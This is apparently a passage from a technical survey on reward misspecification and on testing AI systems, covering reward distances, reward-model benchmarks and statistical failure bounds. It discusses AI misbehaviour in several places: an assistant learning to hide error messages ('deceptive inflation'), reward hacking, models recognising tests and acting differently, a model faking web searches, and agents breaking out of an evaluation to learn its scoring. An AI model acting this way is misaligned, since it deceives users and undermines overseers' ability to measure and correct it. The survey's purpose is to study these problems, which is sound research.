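Staying at the instrumental goal earns 16.8 per step in learned reward, while always moving on earns 2.1. Training therefore keeps the agent at the instrumental goal, where it earns −1 per step in intended reward, the worst possible result. With this ε, the same happens for any M above about 1.08.

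When people compare longer sequences, the learned reward becomes a mixture of immediate reward and value. In this example, a mixture with 13 per cent value is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal, and the necessary share falls towards zero as M grows and ε shrinks. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also describes an agent trained on a learned reward for the computer game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

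This mistake is correctable if the learner knows that people choose by value and knows how they expect the environment to behave. For each state, it can subtract the expected value of the next state after the best action:

R(s) = V(s) − maxₐ E[V(s′)] + constant.

Applying the correction to the learned rewards above, with 1.12 as the constant, recovers exactly 0, −1 and 20. But the correction introduces its own errors if people have false beliefs about what leads to what, or don't plan as well as the formula assumes.

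### Judging what one cannot see

A person may also see only part of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the behaviour by its expected return under that belief. If each course of events always produces the same observations, ordinary training on unlimited comparisons maximises how good the behaviour looks to the rater.

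One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a visible failure 0 and a hidden failure −0.5, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The rater thinks a clean log means success with probability 0.9 and a hidden failure otherwise, so a clean log looks worth 0.85. If half of all installations fail, the two policies compare as follows:

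| Policy | Actual average return | Return as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Hide errors | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation". They call the opposite problem "overjustification", where the system gives up some real value to make good work look good. For example, the assistant could prove each success with a tedious log. If the log reduced the value of a success from 1 to 0.95 but removed all doubt, the rater's estimate would rise from 0.85 to 0.95.

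Their main theorem shows that if training on appearances leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of these two problems. The reason is that

apparent return = actual return + average overestimate − average underestimate.

If a policy looks at least as good to raters as the best policy but has a lower actual return, the raters must overestimate its return more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best policy's. The theorem assumes that raters know what they want and judge consistently by their beliefs, an assumption Lang and colleagues call optimistic.

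The problem would disappear if the rater knew the system's policy and reasoned perfectly. A rater who knew that the assistant hid every failure would value a clean log at 0.25, its actual average. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic and instead suppose that the designers know the rater's beliefs and account for them when learning the reward. Their experiments suggest that this can improve performance, but the reward may still be ambiguous. In the example, the designers can learn from comparisons only that the rater values a clean log 0.85 more than one with an error. That would also be true if success and hidden failure were each worth 0.85, in which case hiding errors would be fine.

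More varied observations can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose that for a riskier installation, the rater thinks a clean log means success only half the time and values it at 0.25. The designers then have two equations for the two unknown values:

- 0.9 × success + 0.1 × hidden failure = 0.85
- 0.5 × success + 0.5 × hidden failure = 0.25

The only solution is 1 for success and −0.5 for hidden failure. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies this approach for returns that are weighted sums of features. It calls a model of the rater's beliefs "complete" if feedback, interpreted with that model, uniquely determines the return function. This requires the designers to know the whole belief model.

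In the example, modest errors in the assumed beliefs have little effect if the two beliefs are very different. If the designers think the rater's confidence in the first case is 0.95 when it is actually 0.9, they infer values of 0.92 and −0.42. But if the rater's confidence in the second case were 0.88, almost the same as in the first, the same mistake would give values of 0.87 and +0.44. A hidden failure would then seem better than a visible one, and training on the corrected reward would again teach the assistant to hide its failures.

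## Testing a reward function before it is used

Designers usually test a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. This takes a lot of computation, and good behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is right. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the learned reward correctly ranks C first but wrongly ranks D above A and B. The trained policy always answers C, so the mistake doesn't show. If a later change makes C unavailable, a policy retrained on the same reward answers D. Bad behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is wrong either, because the training may be at fault. For these reasons, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing reward functions directly, without training a policy.

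### Distances between rewards

Comparing the raw values of two reward functions doesn't work, because doubling a reward changes its values without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative have similar values but rank policies in opposite orders. Gleave and colleagues' distance, equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC), first removes differences that don't affect the ranking.

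1. Put each reward into a canonical form, C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The states S and S′ and the action A are random draws from distributions that the tester chooses.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions.
3. Convert it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The canonical form cancels potential shaping, and correlation doesn't depend on scale, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and opposite ones a distance of 1. When a language model gives one response to each prompt, computing the canonical form means subtracting the average score for that prompt. In the running example, the distance between the specified and intended rewards is 0.12 if the coverage distribution follows the reference policy, and 0.83 if it weights every response equally.

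Gleave and colleagues prove that the policy that is best for the specified reward has a regret, against the policy that is best for the intended reward, of at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · (EPIC distance),

written here for the averaged return J. ‖R‖ is the root mean square of the intended reward. K is the largest ratio between how often either of the two policies makes a transition, at any time step, and how often the coverage distribution includes it. When coverage follows the reference policy, K is 1,000 because of D, which more than cancels the small distance. The canonical form doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so the bound also holds in environments that nobody has seen, provided that K is still valid there.

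Within one environment, EPIC can separate rewards that rank all policies identically. On the slippery floor described earlier, the two rewards for moving right have the same average, yet their EPIC distance is positive. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that use the transition probabilities to remove such differences as well. One canonical form is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

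where S′ is the actual next state and V(s) is the long-run value of state s under any fixed policy. The next step divides the result by a measure of its size, such as the range between the best and worst possible returns. The last step measures how far apart the two standardised rewards are.

With that range and the largest single difference d as the distance, the regret bound takes only a few lines. Write r and r̂ for the standardised intended and specified rewards, and suppose training moves from policy π to π′ without lowering the specified return. Then

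[J(π, R) − J(π′, R)] / range = J(π, r) − J(π′, r)
≤ [J(π, r) − J(π, r̂)] + [J(π′, r̂) − J(π′, r)]
≤ 2d.

This is the 2ε bound, applied after standardising. Skalse and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with some constant in place of 2, for every distance in the family. They also prove that, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the range times d. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

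EPIC has no such lower bound. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could have one in every environment, because if actions don't affect what happens next, all policies may earn the same return. EPIC's upper bound also scales with the size of the reward, which can be large even when policies hardly differ in return. Skalse and colleagues extend the upper bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies, but the extended bound has the same weakness.

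The table compares the bounds for the original example and for the variant in which D is worth 0.7, with every response counting equally. The EPIC bounds would be higher if the average intended reward were not subtracted first.

| Intended reward of D | Range of intended reward | Actual regret of always D | EPIC bound | STARC bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 16 | 1.7 |

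Only the STARC bound for the variant is informative, because it is the only one below the range. It is also fairly tight, since switching from always answering C to a mixture of two thirds D and one third A leaves the specified reward unchanged but loses 0.2.

Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. In large environments, testers have to estimate the distance from samples, and this worked less well. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0. The estimates still put four alternative rewards in the expected order, which is enough for choosing among them, but a regret bound requires the distance itself.

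### The missing intended reward

Both distances require the intended reward, which a designer outside a benchmark rarely has. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a stand-in once, from a large set of human data, and comparing every later reward with it. By the triangle inequality,

distance(specified, intended) ≤ distance(specified, stand-in) + distance(stand-in, intended).

But the designer still needs a bound on the last term. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, since a result is more likely to be right if several methods agree on it. This is reasonable when the methods make independent mistakes, but not when they share the same ones.

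Even when the intended reward is known, the test result depends on which parts of the task the tester checks. Gleave and colleagues demonstrate this with "Mirage", a reward for a maze task that is correct everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward fitted to labels. A policy trained on the intended reward scored −5.2.

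| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture of both | Intended return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks like the better reward when it is judged on random or expert behaviour alone. A mixture of the two reveals its flaw, because the expert's actions take the agent round the wall and the random actions then take it off course. However, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that broad coverage has a drawback, because EPIC's canonical form evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

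### Benchmarks of reward models

For language models, developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which replace the intended reward with labels on a fixed set of responses. The usual score is ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model scores the better response higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished questions from real users. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several equally good answers. Except in the last group, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The best reward model tested scored 84.1.

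RewardBench 2 also tests whether its scores predict how well a reward model chooses between responses to other prompts. A small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

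That is a strong result for mild optimisation. In the running example, a sample of 16 responses includes D only 1.6 per cent of the time, so even a disastrous score for D would barely affect the results. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice among 16 responses mattered less and results on the different tasks stopped correlating.

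The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. They trained the same language model with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. These are five of the results:

| Starting model for the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
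| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The benchmark identifies very bad reward models. Nine of the reward models had normal labels and shared the policy's lineage and training prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their PPO results differed by only 1.2 points. The highest-scoring reward model overall produced almost no improvement. Excluding the three models with reversed labels, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7.

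Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to a mismatch between the starting points of the policy and the reward model, or between their training prompts. The two starting points, Tulu and Llama Instruct, were fairly similar, since both came from training the same base model further in different ways. Only three reward models started from a different model than the policy did, so the evidence for this explanation is weak. They recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and using it on one's own starting model.

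The PPO figures also give a favourable picture because they come from the best checkpoint across several training settings, which hides any later decline from over-optimisation. *R-Align* (2026) gives an example of such a decline. Two language models that were about equally accurate as judges each supervised the training of the same policy. The specified reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests one policy kept improving and the other collapsed.

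More specialised benchmarks address some of the gaps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists tests for long responses, mathematics, images and individual users' preferences. For the last of these, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built pairs in which both responses are of good general quality but only one suits the particular user. No reward model chose correctly more than 76 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. But the main test gave the models no information about the user, so they couldn't score well where the right choice depended on that information. The scores mostly measure how far personal tastes coincide with general ones.

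### Harmless and helpful errors

Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally, although mistakes differ greatly in their effects. The specified reward in the running example correctly ranks 99.6 per cent of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy, but full optimisation on it earns 0. A reward that swapped the scores of A and B but was right about C and D would rank only 33 per cent of these pairs correctly, because most of them compare A with B, yet full optimisation on it would earn 0.8.

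Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which errors matter for policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their model, each response has its own logit, an unnormalised log-probability, which changes at the rate

π(a) · [R̂(a) − J(π, R̂)].

Training makes responses that score above the policy's current average more likely, and the probabilities of common responses change fastest. If a bad response is scored too high but still below the average, training makes it less likely anyway, so the error is usually harmless.

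Some reward errors even speed up training. In one example from Shang and colleagues, the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50 per cent, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is 0. The mediocre response's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.4 and the best one's at 0.05, so the best response becomes less likely at first. If the specified reward wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.9. The best response's logit then rises at 0.095 while all the others fall. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best response starts out rare enough.

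The same mechanism can let a common bad response with a middling score hold up training, even if the score is too low to cause reward hacking. It can also make partial credit harmful. In one experiment, a language model had to satisfy two constraints, one of them much easier at the start. When the model earned half a point for each constraint, it learned only the easy one. When it earned a point only for satisfying both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the two constraints started out about equally easy, both scoring schemes tended to work.

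Errors on rare responses are harmless too, according to another of their theorems, but only for a limited time. If the wrong scores affect responses with total starting probability p, training on the specified and intended rewards gives policies within ε of each other in total variation up to time T, provided that

p ≤ 2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest error and B is 1 in the simplest model. For D, with ε = 0.05, this covers training only up to T = 0.46. By then the logit of C has risen by about 0.01, so training has hardly begun. If it continues for long enough, D still takes over.

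Shang and colleagues use this analysis to adjust ranking accuracy. Their "harm-aware" version doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. They tested it by training four small language models with 13 reward models each, with ArmoRM standing in for the intended reward. The adjusted score usually predicted the gain from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models per comparison, correlations that small are hard to distinguish from zero.

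Those scores came from prompts used in training. When Shang and colleagues calculated accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead, the predictions were much worse, and the correlations were negative. ArmoRM supplied the labels in both cases, so the drop must come from the prompts and responses, not from a different standard of quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance as poorly understood.

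### What a useful test would report

How useful a reward is depends on the policy, the optimiser and the prompts. In the running example, the same specified reward raises intended reward by 0.27 with best-of-30 sampling and lowers it by 0.50 with unrestrained training, so no single score could be right for both uses. A small STARC distance would be valid for any optimiser and starting policy in one environment, because it limits the worst case, but the tester must know the intended reward everywhere a policy could go.

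A more modest test would support a claim about one planned use of the reward. Its report would have to include:

- the starting policy, the prompts, the optimiser and a firm limit on optimisation, such as N or a maximum chi-squared divergence;
- the reward's error on the kinds of responses that optimisation will favour, with a confidence limit;
- the source of the intended rewards and an estimate of how often that source is wrong;
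- the resulting lower bound on intended reward, next to the reference policy's own intended reward.

Estimating the error is the hardest part, but for best-of-N it need not take more labels. A designer planning to use best-of-30 can generate 3,000 responses, keep the highest-scoring one from each group of 30, and score those 100 by hand. The chance of finding D is then 95 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for 100 ordinary responses. Reinforcement learning has no equally simple shortcut, because the trained policy may often produce responses that best-of-30 almost never returns. The designer would have to repeat the labelling as the policy changes, or test the finished policy.

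## Testing a trained policy with a finite number of trials

Testing the trained policy avoids the main difficulty of testing a reward, because the trials include the behaviour that training has made more likely. In the running example, 100 responses from the reference policy will probably not include D. After training at a pressure of 11, the policy answers D 6.1 per cent of the time, and the chance that 100 of its responses include no D is 0.2 per cent.

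Such a test also needs no assumption linking the specified and intended rewards. If the intended reward ranges from 0 to 1 and someone scores n independent responses correctly, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95 per cent confidence,

J(π, R) ≥ sample average − √(ln 20 / (2n)).

The last term is 0.12 for 100 responses and 0.012 for 10,000, and it doesn't depend on the policy's coverage coefficient. But a policy with a good average can still have rare failures, which need a separate limit.

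### What clean trials prove

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.0003 at 95% confidence, or about 300 failures in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3.7/n at the same confidence.

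The 95 per cent describes the method, in that a system that fails more often than the limit has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a system which passed is safe, which also depends on how likely a high failure rate was beforehand. The usual bootstrap and Student intervals are unreliable here because, as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out, they shrink to exactly zero when a sample contains no failures.

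Whether 3/n is low enough depends on how much harm a failure does. If an ordinary use does 1 unit of good and a failure does 10,000 units of harm, then 300 failures in a million uses would do about three times as much harm as all the ordinary uses do good.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the grader recognises every failure, and that the system behaves the same way in testing as in deployment.

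### Trials that resemble real use

If no kind of use is more than w times as common in practice as in the test, the limit becomes 3w/n, by the same reasoning as for the quantilizer. With w = 10 and 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 3,000 failures per million uses. The test gives no limit for any kind of use it leaves out. Even a single setting can matter, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are. For one model and prompt, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

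In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI draw their trials from real users' conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response. Automatic graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

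The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. In 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, the model used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, but the forecast was 1.7. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were also no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But they were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

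### Trials that repeat one another

A test with 10,000 trials may consist of 100 prompts run 100 times each. If failure depends only on the prompt, the test has 100 independent trials. When none of them fail, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then about 30,000 failures in a million uses instead of 300. In *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an AI agent for office work, an audit of 4,352 runs confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all in repeated runs of the same task. Drawing a new random prompt for each trial keeps the trials independent.

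Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found the same clustering in school mathematics problems. When they varied the numbers in a question about juggling balls, 82 per cent of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. To reduce the number of test runs, their method learns which inputs cause failures and tests those more often. It then multiplies each result by the ratio of the input's normal probability to its probability in the test, which keeps the estimate unbiased. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs for the same precision.

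But the method needs examples of failures to learn where they occur, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of models and problems that produced too few failures. The method is therefore better for measuring a failure rate than for showing that a system has no serious failures.

Other methods search the possible responses to a single prompt for failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal signals to identify unfinished responses that may end in failure, and allocates more samples to them. Nazeri and colleagues add up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses they find, which gives a lower limit on the true failure rate for that prompt. A lower limit can prove that a system is dangerous, but proving that it is safe requires an upper limit.

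### Failures that the grader misses

If the grader recognises each failure with probability s, clean trials limit only the rate of recognised failures, and the limit on the rate of all failures becomes 3/(s · n). A grader that catches half of all failures doubles the limit, to 600 in a million after 10,000 clean trials. The test provides no limit for any kind of failure that the grader never catches. Estimating s requires a collection of known failures, which won't include any kind that nobody has recognised.

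Williams and colleagues allow for an imperfect search for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assume that their audit finds any new kind that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. With about 700,000 samples, they can then rule out new kinds that occur more than 28.6 times per million responses, whereas the simple formula would have given a limit of 4.3 per million.

Results also depend on what the testers count as a failure. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), the independent research group METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

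### Systems that recognise a test

Suppose a system recognises 99 per cent of trials as tests and never fails in those. If it completes 10,000 trials without a failure, only 100 of them show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is 3 per cent.

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts of both. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified 99 to 100 per cent of transcripts from standard tests as tests, but did so for only about 5 per cent of real conversations and about 5 per cent of the researchers' simulated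 ones. These results are a strong reason to draw trials from real use.

These figures measure how well models recognise a test when asked, not whether they act on it. A model's own statements also reveal little about whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal that separates tests from real conversations in all six models they examined. Yet at least 94 per cent of each model's responses to test questions showed no sign of suspecting a test, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which responses showed suspicion.

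Evidence is mixed on how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering the internal signal of this awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests. OpenAI also reports that awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results. The 99 per cent calculation describes a worst case, which a guarantee must either cover or rule out.

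In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the necessary stealth on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in actual use. The tests also overlapped, so they provided less independent evidence than their number suggested.

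### Neglect of whatever nobody scores

Training on an evaluation, or selecting systems by it, changes the systems themselves. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that an optimised agent will always put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of the work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
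2. The evaluation covers only K of the N dimensions.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. Its total effort is limited.
5. With T tools, N is at least T + α · T(T − 1)/2, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact.

Let wᵢ be the true importance of dimension i, rᵢ the weight the evaluation gives it, and λ the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang assume that the agent divides its effort as if the importance of each dimension were

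- λ · rᵢ + (1 − λ) · wᵢ if the evaluation covers it;
- (1 − λ) · wᵢ if it doesn't.

They also assume that effort has diminishing returns. The agent does best when a little more effort would be worth the same in every dimension under these distorted weights. The unscored dimensions have the lowest weights relative to their true importance. If the agent put the ideal amount of effort or more into one of them, it would have to put more than the ideal amount into every scored dimension, and the total would exceed its budget. It therefore puts less than the ideal amount of effort into every unscored dimension.

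Suppose accuracy and clarity matter equally in a report, but the evaluation scores only clarity. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 1 on clarity, and quality equal to the square root of effort, the agent puts 80 per cent of its effort into clarity and the rest into accuracy. Neglect of accuracy is inevitable in this model but not necessarily serious, since total quality here is about 5 per cent below the best possible.

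### Which assumptions the conclusion needs

The proof depends on the formula for the agent's weights, particularly the zero reward weight on unscored dimensions. The first four axioms don't imply this. Suppose the evaluator reports only the sum of accuracy and clarity. The report has one dimension and quality has two, but the agent still divides its effort equally between accuracy and clarity, which is ideal.

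Wang and Huang object that a single score can control only one direction in the space of qualities. One direction is enough if it is the one people care about, but a score that controlled it would be the intended reward, which the designer doesn't have. Wang and Huang's theorem therefore resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes, but it is milder because part of the agent's effort still follows the true weights.

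Random evaluation also weakens the conclusion. Suppose the evaluator waits until the report is finished, tosses a coin to decide whether to score accuracy or clarity, and doubles the result. The expected weight on each is 1, and an agent that maximises its expected score divides its effort equally. In general, if the evaluator scores dimension i with probability πᵢ, dividing its intended weight wᵢ by πᵢ removes the distortion. Rarely scored dimensions then need large weights, which make the training signal noisy. Random evaluation doesn't help with a quality that nobody has listed or knows how to measure.

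Adaptive evaluation helps less if it adds each neglected dimension only after someone discovers the problem, because the agent can then shift its effort away from the dimensions that are still not evaluated. It works better if the evaluator chooses what to check after seeing the work and every dimension has some chance of being chosen.

Only the claim about tools depends on the fifth axiom. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, so coverage tends to zero as tools are added if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that. Coverage may not become low until there are many tools. For example, if α is 0.1, N equals its minimum and the budget covers five dimensions per tool, the evaluation can cover everything with 10 tools, 84 per cent with 100 and 10 per cent with 1,000.

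Wang and Huang also conclude that reward hacking then gets worse without limit, but this doesn't follow from lower coverage alone. The table extends the example to many equally important dimensions. In the last column, the evaluation's total weight stays the same but is spread over fewer dimensions as coverage falls.

| Share of dimensions scored | Loss of quality, weight of 1 on each | Loss of quality, fixed total weight |
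|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

When the weights stay at 1, an evaluation that covers almost nothing barely affects the agent, so it mostly follows the true weights. The loss becomes severe only if the same pressure is concentrated on fewer dimensions. This concentration seems plausible for a system trained hard on a narrow reward, but it is an extra assumption.

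### When the grader is the target

If the designer in the running example also graded the final test with the specified reward, a policy that always answered D would pass any number of trials. Even a separate grader can fail this way if it shares the errors that training has exploited, because it then tends to miss the failures that remain.

An agent may also try to influence its grading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents that broke out of an OpenAI evaluation seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Wang and Huang conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, an agent gains more by making its work harder to assess than by improving it, but they have only a partial proof.

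One precaution is to add the grading material only after the agent's process has ended, as *Occamy-1.0* does. This stops the agent from reading or changing the material, but the agent can still produce work that looks better than it is.

### What testing protocols still lack

All these limits apply to failures as the grader defines them. They hold for the intended reward only if the grader's judgements match it, and better statistics can't correct a mismatch.

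Trials can also miss delayed harm. Williams and colleagues simulate only the model's next response, so their trials can't show whether a user slowly becomes dependent on the system or whether code it wrote fails months later. Testers could follow each trial for a year, but by then the system and the way people use it may have changed.

Testing still mostly can't detect or rule out rare, severe failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million simulated ones, and lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to that level takes 30 million trials without a failure. Testers can include more high-risk conversations and correct for this in the estimate, as Williams and colleagues suggest. But old conversations may never trigger failures that come from a new model's new abilities.

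Finally, developers reuse the same test on more than one version of a system. A system that fails once in a thousand uses has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such versions on fresh trials and releases the first that passes, there is a 64 per cent chance that one will be released. For k versions, the limit should be ln(20k)/n instead of 3/n, so with 20 versions each needs about twice as many trials to reach the same limit. This correction works even if every version faces the same trials, as long as the developer learns only whether each version passed. If the developer sees which trials failed and trains on them, the next version can pass by learning those particular cases, so the developer needs new trials to support a limit.

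## Asking a person for help, correction or a veto

Testing finds failures only after training has produced them. A person can step in earlier by showing a system what to do, correcting its reward or vetoing an action. A person can also report harm so that the system becomes more careful. A theorem supports each kind of supervision. The table briefly answers three of the five questions from the opening section. The other two, whether anyone can check the assumptions and what falls outside the guarantee, need more explanation.

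| The person's job | Main assumptions | Human effort | What the theorem bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows what to do when asked | The person's policy is learnable, and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones | A slowly shrinking share of all steps | Extra risk of catastrophe compared with the person |
| Compares pairs of attempts | Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features | One comparison per round | Total regret against the best policy |
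| Allows or vetoes an action | The person judges well, and the system is unsure whether the action is good | One decision per action | Expected gain over acting without asking, by the system's own beliefs |
| Reports bad outcomes | The person sees every loss, and a harmless fallback exists | One report per action | Rate of bad outcomes, against a chosen target |

### Help before acting

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can't rely on trial and error because a mistake could be catastrophic. At each step it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe for T steps is therefore the product μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T, and its regret is the mentor's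 product minus its own.

A product is a much stricter standard than the usual sum. If the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner has a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe at each step, the learner's average shortfall per step is tiny, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000.

The learner never observes the payoffs, because in practice one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It doesn't use a specified reward either, so errors in such a reward can't affect it. It learns only from the mentor's answers and needs some way to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", which means that copying in situation x what the mentor would do in situation x′ adds a risk of at most L times the distance between x and x′.

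Even under this assumption, a learner must in general either ask constantly or almost surely cause a catastrophe. The proof represents situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides this range into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle. Because the risk is zero at the edges, the safe action can differ from one section to the next without violating the assumption, so the learner can't use an answer in one section to infer the safe action in another. A learner that asks far fewer than f questions has to guess in most sections, and in the worst case it guesses wrong about half the time.

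Suppose L is 1, f is 10,000 and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It must guess in at least 90 per cent of the sections, and a wrong guess has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over the million steps these risks add up to about 11.25, so the learner's chance of survival is roughly e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. If the share of steps with a question tends to zero as T grows, one can always choose an f that grows faster than the number of questions but slower than T, and the learner's chance of survival then also tends to zero. This is true even if the learner knows L and all the situations in advance.

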